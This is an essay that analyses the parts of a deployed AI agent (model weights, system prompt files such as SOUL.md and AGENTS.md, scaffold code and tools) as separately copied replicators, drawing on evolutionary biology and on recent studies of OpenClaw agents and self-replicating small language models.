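# Weights, system prompts, scaffolds and tools as separately copied replicators in one AI agent

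## What a deployed agent is made of, and what replicators and interactors are

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The software sends the model a request, carries out the step that the model proposes, returns the result and repeats until the task is over. People copy agents in pieces. Thousands of agents with different instructions can run on one model, and people can copy one instruction file between agents that run on different models. Evolutionary biologists call something that leaves copies a replicator and something that interacts with its environment as a unit an interactor, and the two need not be the same thing. A deployed agent looks like one interactor that carries several replicators. If it is, knowing that one kind of agent has spread is not enough to tell which of its pieces the spread depended on.

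### The parts of an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, is a useful example because many of its parts are text files that anyone can open. It is open source, and people host it themselves. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, describes a set of these agents on rented virtual machines. Owners talk to their agents through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or a similar service.

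Suppose an owner messages their agent on Telegram, asking it to move Thursday's call to Friday and tell the team on Discord. The message reaches the Gateway, the installation's central program. The Gateway is part of the scaffold (or harness), the code that calls the model in a loop, manages what the model sees and carries out its actions.

Before the model receives the request, the scaffold builds a system prompt, the standing text that comes before anything the user writes. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the code provides fixed sections on topics such as tool use and safety, and the scaffold then adds files from the agent's folder, called the workspace. SOUL.md sets the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. AGENTS.md contains operating rules, such as the one in OpenClaw's *Default AGENTS.md* that requires the agent to confirm any destructive action the user did not ask for. TOOLS.md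 holds the owner's notes on how to use the tools, which might include the name of the right Discord channel. The file grants no tools, and according to OpenClaw, core tools are always present whatever it contains, subject to a separate tool policy.

The prompt also lists the installed skills. A skill is a document that explains how to do one class of task, and to save space the scaffold lists only a short entry with the path to the full file. The scaffold sends all this to the model the owner chose in the gateway settings, say Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model's weights, the trained numbers that define it, turn the text into a reply. Here the reply would be a request to read the file for "gog", a skill that covers Google Calendar. The scaffold reads the file, adds its contents to the conversation and sends it back to the model. The model then proposes a command, and the scaffold runs it, which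 moves the call on the calendar to Friday. The loop repeats a few more times for Discord and ends with a note to the owner in the tone SOUL.md prescribes.

In *Phronix*, Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) describe the same division of labour for agents in general. A model can only emit text, and it keeps nothing between calls except what the harness puts back into the prompt.

| Part | In an OpenClaw installation | How an owner changes it |
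|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model that the gateway settings name | Edits one field |
| System prompt | SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and other files that load at the start of a session | Edits or replaces a text file |
| Scaffold | The OpenClaw program | Installs another release |
| Tool configuration | TOOLS.md, the tool policy, the skill folders | Adds or deletes a folder, edits settings |

The Bau Lab guide uses "scaffold" for the workspace files, while the table uses it only for the code. The file layout has also changed. OpenClaw's current map of the folder, *Agent workspace*, no longer lists TOOLS.md and puts the tool notes in a section of AGENTS.md.

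### Changing one part and keeping the rest

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. One agent kept the default files. Four had the same set-up apart from SOUL.md, and four had different versions of AGENTS.md. The other four replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, or one of two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. All thirteen shared a server, a release of the scaffold and an identical HEARTBEAT.md, the file that guides an agent's routine when a timer wakes it. Each agent went through about 400 sessions. The sentence that woke the agents also differed between groups, pointing the personality agents to SOUL.md and the model agents only to the platform. This matters for comparing the size of the effects,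 but it hardly affects the narrower point that an agent keeps working after its model, persona or rules are swapped.

The scaffold can also change while the files stay the same. OpenClaw's *Release notes* describe new default guidance that goes into new workspaces "without rewriting existing personalized files". OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* added support for two more models, GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3, so a newer scaffold widened the choice of weights. The loop can be replaced too, since OpenClaw can hand a session to Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Codex finds AGENTS.md by itself, while OpenClaw forwards SOUL.md and the other files. Devarajan and colleagues similarly combined parts from different companies by running OpenAI's gpt-5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Many skills come from third parties, and their availability changes independently of OpenClaw's releases.

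The parts also sit in different places, so copying one does not copy the others. OpenClaw advises owners to back up the workspace with git, a program that records successive versions of a set of files. The workspace contains SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and any skills specific to it. The configuration file stays outside, along with credentials and the centrally managed skills. Someone who clones the workspace onto a new machine therefore gets the persona and the rules, and has to carry over the configuration separately. With a hosted model, the installation never contains the weights at all. It contains a short name, and the provider keeps and copies the weights on its own servers. (How good a record each of these routes leaves is a separate matter.)

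### Replicators

Richard Dawkins introduced the term "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) because he wanted something more general than "gene". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes his definition from *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), "anything in the universe of which copies are made". For questions about selection, the definition must also require that differences pass to the copies. SOUL.md meets both conditions. If an owner changes a line and someone then clones the workspace, the clone has the new line, and so will a clone of the clone. A chain in which each copy comes from an earlier one is a line of descent.

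Dawkins gave replicators three properties: longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity. Files are copied more faithfully than genes. Git reproduces SOUL.md exactly, and new variants come from editing, hardly ever from copying errors. Fecundity, the number of copies, differs enormously between the parts of one agent, since a popular model may serve a great many agents while a particular persona file exists once. Longevity is how long the line of copies lasts, not how long any single object does. When a gene replicates in cell division, each copy keeps only half the original material, but the sequence persists. Likewise, a persona file can outlast every disk that has held it.

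Prompt files may lack the persistence a replicator needs. The default AGENTS.md includes instructions for the agent to keep SOUL.md current and to inform the user of any change, so the agent may rewrite its own persona. Wilson and colleagues withheld write permission from their agents to prevent this kind of drift. George Williams, the American biologist whose 1966 book Dawkins built on, counted hereditary information as a gene in the evolutionary sense if the selection for or against it was several or many times stronger than its own rate of change. A persona file that its owner rewrites every week would probably fail this test, however many people copied it, because it would become a different file before any advantage could affect the number of copies. A released file of weights passes much more easily, because fine-tuning (further training on new data) produces a new variant and leaves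 the old file unchanged.

The test can also apply to part of a file, since one rule inside AGENTS.md could survive fifty rewrites of the text around it. Dawkins faced the same problem with chromosomes, and he let the size of the replicator depend on how often copying breaks a stretch of DNA apart. Only short stretches last when sex shuffles the genes, but he was willing to treat the entire genome of an asexual organism as a single replicator. By this reasoning, the number of replicators in an agent depends on how people copy agents, and it can change. When TOOLS.md was a separate file, an owner could copy someone's rules without the tool notes. The notes are now inside AGENTS.md, so a person who copies the whole file takes both.

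*The Extended Phenotype* also distinguishes active replicators, which influence their own chances of being copied, from passive ones, which don't. Dawkins suggested DNA that the cell never transcribes as a possible passive case. He was less sure about a photocopied page, since people choose which pages to copy partly for what is written on them. Prompt files are hard to classify for the same reason. If a SOUL.md makes an agent pleasant to deal with and other owners ask for the file, its content helps it spread, so it is active. But OpenClaw's set-up creates the default SOUL.md in each new workspace that lacks one, so the number of copies is not evidence that anyone prefers its wording.

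Some copies are also dead ends. Dawkins called a replicator "germ-line" if its line of descendants could in principle continue forever, which excludes the altered genes in a person's immune cells, for example. OpenClaw makes comparable copies when an agent starts a temporary sub-agent. In versions that still have TOOLS.md, the scaffold loads that file and AGENTS.md into the sub-agent's prompt but leaves out SOUL.md. The text in that prompt is normally not copied again, but the files in the workspace still can be.

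The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doesn't accept that evolution needs replicators. He prefers an older account, which requires that a population vary, that the variation affect reproductive success, and that offspring resemble their parents to some degree. Exact copying is then a special case. His objection has some force for prompts, because an owner who reads another person's AGENTS.md and writes something similar from memory has passed on a resemblance without copying a file. It matters less for weights, code and cloned folders, which are ordinarily copied exactly.

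### Interactors

Dawkins paired the replicator with the vehicle, a fairly discrete thing, typically an organism, that houses replicators and works to preserve and spread them. He came to think the vehicle unimportant, and wrote in 1994 that he had coined the word "not to praise it but to bury it". David Hull, a philosopher of biology, kept the concept but renamed it the interactor. In 1980 he defined an interactor as an entity that interacts directly, as a cohesive whole, with its environment in a way that makes replication differential, meaning that some replicators leave more copies than others because of what happens to the interactor.

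Hull objected to the word "vehicle" because a vehicle is passive and steered by its passengers, whereas an organism's own interactions with its surroundings cause some genes to outnumber others. The word also suggests that replicators build the thing they ride in, as genes help build a body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is too narrow even for biology. Transposons, stretches of DNA that can insert themselves elsewhere in the genome, multiply through properties of the DNA itself, so the same molecule is both replicator and interactor, with no separate vehicle.

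Hull's term fits agents better for much the same reason. An owner or a company brings the parts together, since SOUL.md does not build the weights and the weights need not have written the scaffold. One could still treat the weights as in control and everything else as their extended phenotype (effects outside the body, such as a beaver's dam), but that is a substantive claim, and we should not build it into the vocabulary. From here on, "interactor" means the running agent, with its weights, prompt, scaffold and tools working together on someone's tasks. Its owner sees whether it moved the call from Thursday to Friday, and keeps, copies, alters or deletes parts of the agent accordingly.

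### What "unit of selection" asks

Biologists have argued for decades about the unit of selection, and some of the argument came from using one phrase for several questions. The philosopher of biology Elisabeth Lloyd separated four:

- What interacts with the environment as a whole, so that its success affects which replicators leave copies?
- What do the copies copy?
- What benefits in the long run from the process?
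- What shows the adaptations, the features that selection has built up?

The answers to these questions can differ without contradicting each other. Dawkins's claim that adaptations are always for the good of replicators is about benefit, so it is compatible with the fact that beehives and sperm cells also interact with their environments. For agents, the main question is what gets copied and how that bears on interaction. An agent succeeds or fails as a whole, but an owner who likes the result may pass on only one of its files.

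When one agent configuration becomes more common than another, finding out which of its parts selection favoured requires comparing each part with its rivals. In Dawkins's account, a gene competes with its alleles, the alternative versions that could occupy the same place on the chromosome, while for any one gene "other genes are just a part of its environment". An agent has similar places. Its model setting selects one main model at a time, so Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.4 are rivals there, and one SOUL.md excludes another. Skills are less exclusive, because an agent can have dozens, but when two share a name, OpenClaw gives precedence to the one in the workspace.

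In an invented population of a hundred agents, fifty run model A with persona file P and fifty run model B with persona file Q. A year later, eighty run A with P and twenty run B with Q. Owners may have wanted A, and P spread because it came with A, which geneticists call hitchhiking. Or they may have wanted P, with A as the hitchhiker, or each may have helped a little. A may also be better than B only when it runs with P, an interaction effect, in which case neither part would keep its advantage when paired with something else. The counts are the same in every case, so telling the cases apart requires looking at agents that run A with Q and B with P.

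## The view that only the weights are replicators and the rest is their extended phenotype

One answer to the puzzle of models A and B and personas P and Q is that only the two models compete, because the weights are the only replicators in an agent. It treats the system prompt, scaffold and tool configuration as effects of the weights, much as a dam is an effect of a beaver's genes. If persona P became common, that counts as part of how model A fared. This view fits ordinary speech, since people say that a model has become popular but rarely say so of a folder of files.

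### The case for the weights

Nearly all the information in an agent is in the weights. A two-page SOUL.md is a few thousand bytes, while Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, has 0.6 billion parameters, which take up over a gigabyte at two bytes each. When the agent moved the call from Thursday to Friday, the prompt supplied a tone and a list of skills, but the weights supplied the ability to understand the request and turn a skill's instructions into a working command.

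Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a limit on what a prompt can add. Take two states of the world, w₁ and w₂, and a text that gives evidence of each, obs(w₁) and obs(w₂). A model F with fixed weights θ can distinguish them if at least one context c, placed before the evidence, makes its predictions for the next token differ:

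F_θ(c + obs(w₁)) ≠ F_θ(c + obs(w₂))

The set of all pairs that the model can distinguish depends only on the weights θ, because the definition covers every possible context. A prompt is one of those contexts, so it can bring out a distinction that the weights support but cannot add a pair to the set.

The proof is short and hard to dispute, but it assumes the evidence stays the same, and an agent's tools change the evidence. A model can tell a free Friday from a full one if it has a calendar tool but not otherwise, although its weights are the same in both cases. Dalla Riva also separates the loss that occurs because a model's weights lack a distinction from the loss that occurs because the model fails to use a distinction its weights contain. Scratchpads, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, can reduce the second kind of loss without changing the weights. An owner deciding whether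 to keep an agent sees only the combined result.

Weights also qualify easily as replicators. The file can be copied exactly, and the copies have descendants through fine-tuning and distillation, in which developers train a new model on an older one's output. Some open models have published family trees. But prompt files can also be copied exactly, and distillation can copy a model poorly. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) trained a network with random starting weights to imitate Qwen3-0.6B-Base, using text sampled from the parent. After 2 billion tokens, which took one rented NVIDIA H200 about two days, the child beat chance on a set of benchmarks by roughly a third as much as its parent did. A company can afford far more training than that. Even so, a distilled model is a descendant only in the sense that it resembles its parent, because it contains no copy of the parent's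 file.

### Trained models as a Darwinian population

Dalla Riva then argues that trained models can evolve. In this account, a training run counts as development, and evolution happens between whole trained models as people copy, modify, deploy, distil or abandon them. Definition 42 introduces a "model-lineage population", a finite set of lineages over a period in which the tasks people give models stay roughly the same. During evaluation, each lineage has a fixed encoding, meaning a fixed way of dividing the states of the world into those the model distinguishes and those it treats as the same. A lineage can have descendants by passing on a checkpoint (a saved file of weights), or by distillation, fine-tuning or retraining with a changed design.

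According to Proposition 43, such a population is Darwinian if four conditions hold:

- Descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, which may be weights, architecture, tokenizer (the component that splits text into units), training recipe or dataset.
- Lineages differ in their encodings because of inherited modifications.
- The better a lineage's expected success in deployment, the more likely people are to copy it, keep it or build on it.
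- Success in deployment depends on how the whole trained model performs across the relevant tasks.

The conclusion follows almost immediately, because these conditions amount to heredity, variation and differential reproduction. The important question is whether real models meet them. Dalla Riva does not claim that they do, and considers the conditions more plausible for controlled populations of tiny models than for the commercial market.

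Even where these arguments hold, they support something broader than the weights-only view. A successor that a company retrains from scratch on its parent's dataset counts as a descendant, although it has none of its parent's weights. One of Dalla Riva's own experiments is rather like this, because selection acts on a number in the training recipe, the share of Lisp code in the training text that keeps its brackets. Models scored well if they predicted valid code better than code with shuffled brackets. Over 25 generations the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89, so recipes with more bracketed code became more common, and training produced the weights from those recipes.

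The condition about whole trained models is also a problem once the model is inside an agent. Owners judge the model together with its prompt and scaffold, so a mediocre model could spread because it has a good scaffold.

### The beaver's dam and Dawkins's test

A defender of this view needs Dawkins's idea of the extended phenotype to treat the prompt and scaffold as effects of the weights. An organism's phenotype is usually taken to be its body and behaviour, but Dawkins thought it arbitrary to exclude effects outside the body. Suppose some beavers carry alleles that lead them to build better dams. Better dams make better lakes, and beavers with better lakes leave more young, who inherit the alleles. These alleles spread in the same way as alleles for sharper teeth, except that one of the steps lies outside the body. Laland and Sterelny (2006) describe this as the standard treatment of dam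 building. Biologists model it entirely through the benefit to the dam-building alleles, which have replaced now-extinct alternatives.

In "Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended" (2004), Dawkins restricted the term to "candidate adaptations for the benefit of alleles responsible for variations in them". Differences between artefacts must therefore result from differences between replicators, and must affect how often those same replicators are copied. A building is not part of its architect's extended phenotype, because its design doesn't make the architect's alleles more or less likely to spread.

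For an agent, the test applies with weights in place of alleles. A developer might write an AGENTS.md file with a rule that the agent must ask before it deletes anything, and would probably write the same rule for a different model. The differences between this prompt and another developer's mostly follow from differences between the two people, so the prompt fails the test.

Rules that developers write to correct a particular model's bad habits are a partial exception. Insofar as a habit caused the rule, the rule is an effect of that model's weights, and Dawkins counted some effects on other organisms' behaviour as extended phenotypes, such as a cuckoo chick's power to make a reed warbler feed it. The rule might even help the weights spread, if it gives the developer less reason to switch models.

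A prompt written by the model looks like a more promising example of extended phenotype. After some months of an agent's own edits, SOUL.md may consist mostly of the model's sentences. But if two agents run the same weights and one ends up with a cheerful SOUL.md and the other with a terse one, the difference must come from their owners, their histories or chance, not the weights. Weights could explain a difference between models if agents on one model drifted towards cheerfulness while agents on another, with similar owners, drifted towards terseness. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues can't show whether such drift occurs, because their agents had no write permission.

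The effect on copying is uncertain too. An owner who likes a SOUL.md may keep paying for the model that wrote it, and if enough owners did this, the provider would have a reason to run that model on more servers. But the owner may instead keep the file and switch to a rival model, which would then benefit from it.

Hintze's experiments include a clear case of a model-written scaffold that fails to qualify as the model's extended phenotype. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the programs from which the study's small models replicate, as well as the code around them. Hintze also gave seven other models a common prompt, and they wrote working programs that differed. GPT-6.1 Sol's, for example, built a network that looks only at the current byte and the one before it. (Each of the seven had a single conversation, so some of the variety may be chance.) However well a program replicates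 in Hintze's sandbox, it does nothing to increase the number of copies of the large model that wrote it, so it is like the architect's building.

A scaffold would pass if it ran the model that wrote it and made that model more likely than its rivals to leave copies. OpenClaw runs weights from many companies, so an improvement to it benefits all of them, whichever model wrote the code. (Some systems do let a model rewrite its own scaffold.)

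### When a text is the genome

Hintze compared five ways in which a language model could reproduce, and they differ in what the offspring inherits.

| Mode | What the offspring inherits | Where variation comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The exact weights | Nowhere | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Text as genome, retraining every generation | A text | Sampling errors | Replicates, and selection improves it |
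| Weights as genome | The weights | Mutations made by a program that the weights express | Dies out, stops mutating, or improves a little and stalls |
| Teaching | A text and part of the parent's knowledge | Sampling errors | Passes on the text almost exactly, the knowledge only in part |
| Copy and fine-tune | The weights and a training corpus | Changes to the corpus | Hintze did not test it |

When the genome is text, the smallest ancestor is a Python program of 1,791 bytes. The surrounding software, which Hintze calls the box, prompts a model with "Let there be life!", and the model emits the program one byte at a time. The box then runs the program, which builds a new network and trains it on the program's own text until the new model can emit that text. The text is therefore both the instructions for building the offspring and the material the offspring memorises. The sandbox prevents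 a new model from reading its parent's weight file, so everything it inherits has to pass through the text.

Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and sampled 20 offspring texts from each model. Exact copies made up 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 in successive generations. The rest had substitutions, all of them lethal. One saved the new model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the box would not find it. To test whether harmless mutations are inherited, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. One viable mutant had "evs." in a comment where its parent had "ever". All 20 of its children had "evs.", and so did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

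Selection also works on these texts. Hintze deliberately built a bad copier, with only about 5.5% of its offspring being exact copies, and let a population of 100 compete for a fixed amount of computing. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies.

This reverses the usual assignment, in which the weights are the genome and text is something they produce. The smallest ancestor's network has 1,185,409 parameters, about 660 for every byte of the program, and training rebuilds all of them in each generation. Training here plays the role of development, and the weights are the phenotype. The argument from size therefore looks weaker, since the largest part of a system need not be the part that offspring inherit. The experiment doesn't make ordinary prompts into genomes, because nobody rebuilds Gemini from a SOUL.md. But it does show that whether the weights are the replicator depends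 on what gets copied.

Hintze also tried the arrangement that the weights-only view describes. The model again writes a program, but this program loads the parent's weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as the child. If the parent makes an error in writing the program, the child does not inherit it. The child does inherit changes in the weights, and these can alter the program that every later generation writes. The program clearly passes Dawkins's test, because differences in it follow from differences in the weights and it determines whether those weights are copied.

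This setup evolved poorly. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, selecting for skill at a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Accuracy among the viable models rose from 50% to an average of between 57% and 60%. At the highest rate, most populations died out because mutations broke the copying program faster than selection could remove them. Twelve populations at that rate stopped evolving instead, after nearly every viable model had come to write "#0" into the line that mutates the weights, which turned the rest of the line into a comment. Those models copied themselves exactly and took over, since none of their children had a lethal mutation. A single lineage had reached a perfect score in 107 steps when the genome was a text and frequent mutations were confined to the part that plays the game.

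These models are tiny and were tested in a narrow range of settings, and an engineer who fine-tunes a real model does much better than random noise. But the frozen populations complicate the claim that exact copying counts in favour of the weights, because exact copying preserves existing variants without producing new ones. New variants of deployed models come from training, so a full account of how weights evolve has to include the data and recipes that people reuse from one model to the next.

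### A prompt that stays when the model goes

The main objection to the weights-only view is that people replace the weights and keep the prompt. Suppose an owner adds a rule to AGENTS.md while using one company's model, switches to another company's model, and then gives a clone of the workspace to a friend who uses a third company's model. The rule has been used with three sets of weights, which need not descend from one another, and it reached the friend's agent through the cloned workspace rather than through the weights.

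A defender can reply that dams and burrows outlast their builders too. A young beaver may grow up behind a dam that its grandparents built, but nobody concludes that the dam is a replicator. Biologists call this ecological inheritance. *The Niche Construction Perspective*, by Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, defines it as the modified states of the environment that organisms leave to their descendants. On the defender's reading, AGENTS.md is likewise part of a modified environment that one model leaves to the next.

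Their example of lactose tolerance shows how much the reply can explain. Dairy farming put milk into the adult diet, and alleles for digesting milk in adulthood then spread. The sceptics treat farming like a change of climate, which makes one allele more successful than another. Laland, the advocate, objects that this reduces farming to a background condition when farming caused the whole episode. The two accounts differ more in style of explanation than in findings. Prompts could work the same way. If most owners kept a standard AGENTS.md, models that followed such files well would win more users, and providers would build more models like them. The file would influence which weights spread without being a replicator itself.

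However, this reply gives up half of the original view, because ecological inheritance includes a great deal that Dawkins's test excludes. Scott-Phillips and colleagues mention seabird droppings that turn island shrubland into grassland, which are not an extended phenotype of the birds. Dairy farming also fails the test, because there are no alleles for it whose success could explain it. So a defender who classes the prompt as inherited environment can still say that only the weights are replicators, but can no longer call the prompt their extended phenotype on that ground. Dawkins rejected the wider notion, writing in 2004 that niche construction "is a phrase that should be abandoned forthwith".

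Supporters of the wider notion might not help the defender either. Laland and Sterelny criticise the standard treatment of the dam because it leaves out how the lake changes selection on the beavers. Mesoudi, Blanchet and colleagues (2013), in *Is Non-genetic Inheritance Just a Proximate Mechanism?*, count both ecological and cultural inheritance among several inheritance systems besides genes. A file that passes from owner to owner seems closer to cultural inheritance than to the ecological inheritance of a lake.

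The choice between the two readings depends on whether the artefact merely persists or is also copied along with any changes to it. A beaver dam persists, but if a flood cuts a notch in it, young beavers that leave to build elsewhere do not copy the notch into their own dams. A new rule in AGENTS.md, however, is copied to every clone, whatever model the clone runs.

It is less clear whether text that the model wrote belongs to the weights' extended phenotype, but experiments could test this. Researchers could delete an agent's SOUL.md and let the same weights write a new one under similar conditions. If the old content came back, as a dam does when beavers repair it, the weights must have carried the information. Researchers could also give the old file to a different model that was allowed to edit it. If the new model soon rewrote the file in its own style, that would suggest the text depends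 on the weights. If the content instead survived the change of model and was copied into clones, it would have its own line of descent.

The experiment is hardly necessary for much of an ordinary workspace, since no weights could regenerate the name of the owner's Discord channel or a rule the owner made up last week. To show that selection acts on such text, one would also have to show that agents with a particular wording leave more copies because of that wording.

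## The view that each part is a replicator, like an organelle genome or a plasmid

If an owner makes up a rule and a friend later copies the file that contains it, the rule has a line of descent that no set of weights can explain. On one view, the file is therefore a replicator alongside the weights, as is anything else that people copy separately. A deployed agent then carries co-replicators, which are two or more replicators that share an interactor but are copied by separate routes or at separate times.

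Many organisms contain more than one separately copied replicator. Plant and animal cells contain at least two genomes, and many bacteria carry small extra loops of DNA that can move into other bacteria. Biologists have worked out in some detail what happens when replicators share an organism but are passed on in different ways.

### Genes that leave by the same route

Genes on the chromosomes in the nucleus mostly come from both parents, while genes outside the nucleus usually come from the mother alone. In *Cytoplasmic Inheritance and Intragenomic Conflict*, Cosmides and Tooby (1981) asked how selection should shape a body built by both kinds of genes. They proposed dividing a genome into sets of genes that replicate together, which they called coreplicons. Whatever produces the most copies of one gene in a coreplicon also produces the most copies of the others. The ordinary chromosomes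 form one coreplicon, the maternally inherited genes outside the nucleus form another, and sex-determining factors can form more.

Alleles compete within a coreplicon. Two coreplicons are in conflict if the spread of one correlates negatively with the spread of the other, and in harmony if the correlation is positive.

Membership does not require DNA. Cosmides and Tooby include parts of the surface of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, where new proteins settle according to the pattern of existing structures. If the pattern changes, descendants inherit the change even though their DNA is the same.

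Richard Dawkins made a related argument in the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*. Snails with certain parasitic flukes have thicker shells than snails without them. A thick shell protects both snail and fluke, but it uses resources the snail could have put into offspring. That loss does little harm to the fluke's genes, because they are not passed on in the snail's eggs or sperm. Some bacteria that live in beetles, by contrast, are passed on in the beetle's eggs, so whatever helps the beetle reproduce also helps them. Dawkins concluded that an animal's own genes cooperate for the same reason: they all reach the next generation through the same eggs or sperm.

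Sorting the parts of an OpenClaw agent by exits gives different groups from the usual division into weights, prompt, scaffold and tools. When people clone whole workspaces, everything in the folder forms one coreplicon, which includes some of the agent's skills but not the centrally managed ones. If every owner copied the entire disk instead, the persona, rules, skills, settings and scaffold would form one coreplicon, and only the hosted weights would be outside it. The view that each part is a replicator is therefore a little too neat, because the kinds of file are only a rough guide to what people copy together.

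Parts that are copied by different routes can still benefit from the same good work. An owner who likes an agent may keep paying for the model and also recommend the persona file to a friend. Conflict arises when a change helps one part get copied at the expense of another.

### Male sterility in plants

The standard biological example is cytoplasmic male sterility, in which a gene outside the nucleus, in the mitochondria, stops a plant from making pollen. Mitochondria are the parts of the cell that release energy from food, and they have their own small genome. Suppose that every plant in a species normally makes both pollen and seeds, and that mitochondria are inherited only through seeds. Suppose also that a mutation in one plant's mitochondrial DNA stops it from making pollen, and the plant uses the saved resources to make 10% more seeds.

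The mitochondria gain from this and lose nothing. Suppose an ordinary plant passes its mitochondria to 100 seeds and a plant with the mutation passes them to 110. The ratio of mutant to ordinary mitochondria then rises by 10% a generation. If the mutation starts in 1% of plants and pollen remains plentiful, it reaches half of them in about 48 generations. Cosmides and Tooby similarly argue that in animals, producing males or sperm is a complete loss to maternally inherited genes outside the nucleus.

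The arithmetic is different for nuclear genes, because every seed gets one set from its mother and one from its father. The ordinary plant passes on 200 sets, one to each of the 100 seeds it bears and, on average, another 100 through its pollen to seeds on other plants. The plant without pollen passes on only 110, little more than half as many. It would have to produce 200 seeds, twice the normal number, to match the ordinary plant.

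This gives an advantage to any restorer, a nuclear gene that turns pollen production back on. The advantage grows as the mutation spreads, because fewer plants supply the pollen. When half the plants make no pollen, each of the others fathers about 210 seeds, 100 on a plant like itself and 110 on one without pollen. If a plant with a rare restorer loses only its ten extra seeds, it passes on about 310 sets of nuclear genes instead of 110.

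Once every plant has the restorer, they all make pollen again and look normal, although their mitochondria may still carry the mutation. Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues (2015), in *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies in Small, but not Large, Experimental Populations*, suggest that restorers may also hide similar mitochondrial elements in animals, which would make such elements more common than biologists think.

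A rough equivalent for an agent would be an addition to AGENTS.md that makes the file work well on any model, including cheap ones. Suppose 10% more people copy the file as a result, but some existing users switch away from the model it was written on. The file would gain copies while that model's weights lost users. The provider might respond by training its next model to benefit much more from the file than rival models do, which would be a restorer of sorts. This example is hypothetical, but it shows how prompt and weights could conflict even though an agent needs both to run.

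One objection is that the larger partner should win any conflict with a smaller one. In the 1970s some biologists argued that if a few genes act against the rest, the rest of the genome will evolve to suppress them. Egbert Leigh called this a "parliament of the genes". Cosmides and Tooby reply that nothing guarantees a countermeasure for every mutation, and that a small amount of DNA can redirect much more, as viruses do when they infect a cell. The same reply applies to the argument that the weights must be what selection acts on because they contain nearly all the information. A two-page prompt could affect which agents owners keep, whatever the size of the model, but whether it does is an empirical question.

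The comparison with organelles is weaker when it comes to copying. The nucleus has no copy of the organelle genome and cannot rebuild it if the organelles are destroyed, and the organelles depend on nuclear genes for many of their components. Weights and a personal AGENTS.md are similar in that neither can regenerate the other. But in a cell this mutual dependence also ties their reproduction together, because organelles normally have to be passed on in a cell with a nucleus. The parts of an agent can be copied separately. For example, a provider can put a model on a thousand more servers without creating a new SOUL.md, and a cloned workspace can sit on a disk for a year without a model.

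Pollen and seeds also draw on one plant's limited resources, so a plant that stops making one can make more of the other. Cloning a folder, by contrast, uses no resources on a provider's servers. The prompt and the weights conflict only through what people do afterward, such as switching models.

### Competition inside a cell and between cells

An organelle genome can also spread while harming the cell, without changing how the organism reproduces. Nuclear genes replicate once each time the cell divides, but mitochondrial genomes replicate throughout the cell's life. A cell can contain thousands of copies, so a version that replicates faster can displace the others even if it makes the cell function worse. Healthier cells, if there are any, then outcompete the cells full of harmful mitochondria.

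Taylor, Zeyl and Cooke (2002) tested this in baker's yeast in *Conflicting levels of selection in the accumulation of mitochondrial defects*. Yeast can survive without respiration, and cells that lose the ability to respire form small colonies called petites. About 1% of cells become petites, according to *A positive role for yeast extrachromosomal rDNA circles?*, and in crosses the mitochondria of some petites can take over completely.

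Taylor and colleagues built strains whose cells contained both normal mitochondrial genomes and genomes with a defect that destroys respiration. They grew these strains in cultures with different effective population sizes, a measure of how many individuals contribute to later generations. The inability to respire evolved only in the small populations, because competition between cells suppressed the defect in large ones.

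They also ran a control with mitochondrial mutations that make yeast resistant to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. The frequency of these mutations did not tend to change at any population size. A small population therefore does not make every mitochondrial variant spread, which fits the explanation that the defective genomes had an advantage inside the cell.

Phillips and colleagues ran a similar test in an animal, the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis briggsae*. Many natural strains carry mitochondrial genomes that are missing a piece, usually about 870 to 890 base pairs of DNA. These shorter genomes have a transmission advantage of about 1% a generation over intact ones, and no study has found any benefit to the worms. The researchers kept six strains at four population sizes (1, 10, 100 and 1,000 worms), with five replicates of each combination, and let the resulting 120 lines evolve for up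 to 50 generations.

Lines bred from a single worm each generation were more likely to build up high levels of the shortened genomes, while the levels fell in some populations of 1,000 worms. New deletions appeared and persisted almost only in small populations. The strains also differed, partly because some carry a change in the mitochondrial DNA that makes the deletion less likely to form.

Nothing comparable happens to a SOUL.md, because an agent has one copy and no rival versions multiply inside it. Notes that the agent rewrites may be a closer match. Suppose an agent regularly condenses its own history, and a certain kind of remark tends to survive each summary, perhaps because it is phrased as an important rule. The remark would persist in that agent whether or not it helped with any task. An owner's only agent is like a worm line with a population of one, since there is no better agent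 to replace it. A company that runs a thousand agents and replaces the worst each month with copies of the best would remove such remarks if they did noticeable harm. The yeast and worm results suggest that useless text should build up mostly in agents that nobody compares with others, and a company with access to its agents' notes could check this.

The worm research also includes a biological equivalent of replacing one part of an agent and keeping the rest. Phillips and colleagues describe hybrid strains, made in an earlier study, that combined the mitochondria of one strain with the nucleus of another. Worms from the strain with the most deletions had raised levels of damaging oxygen compounds. Either genome could have been responsible, but the hybrids showed that the mitochondrial DNA was a major cause.

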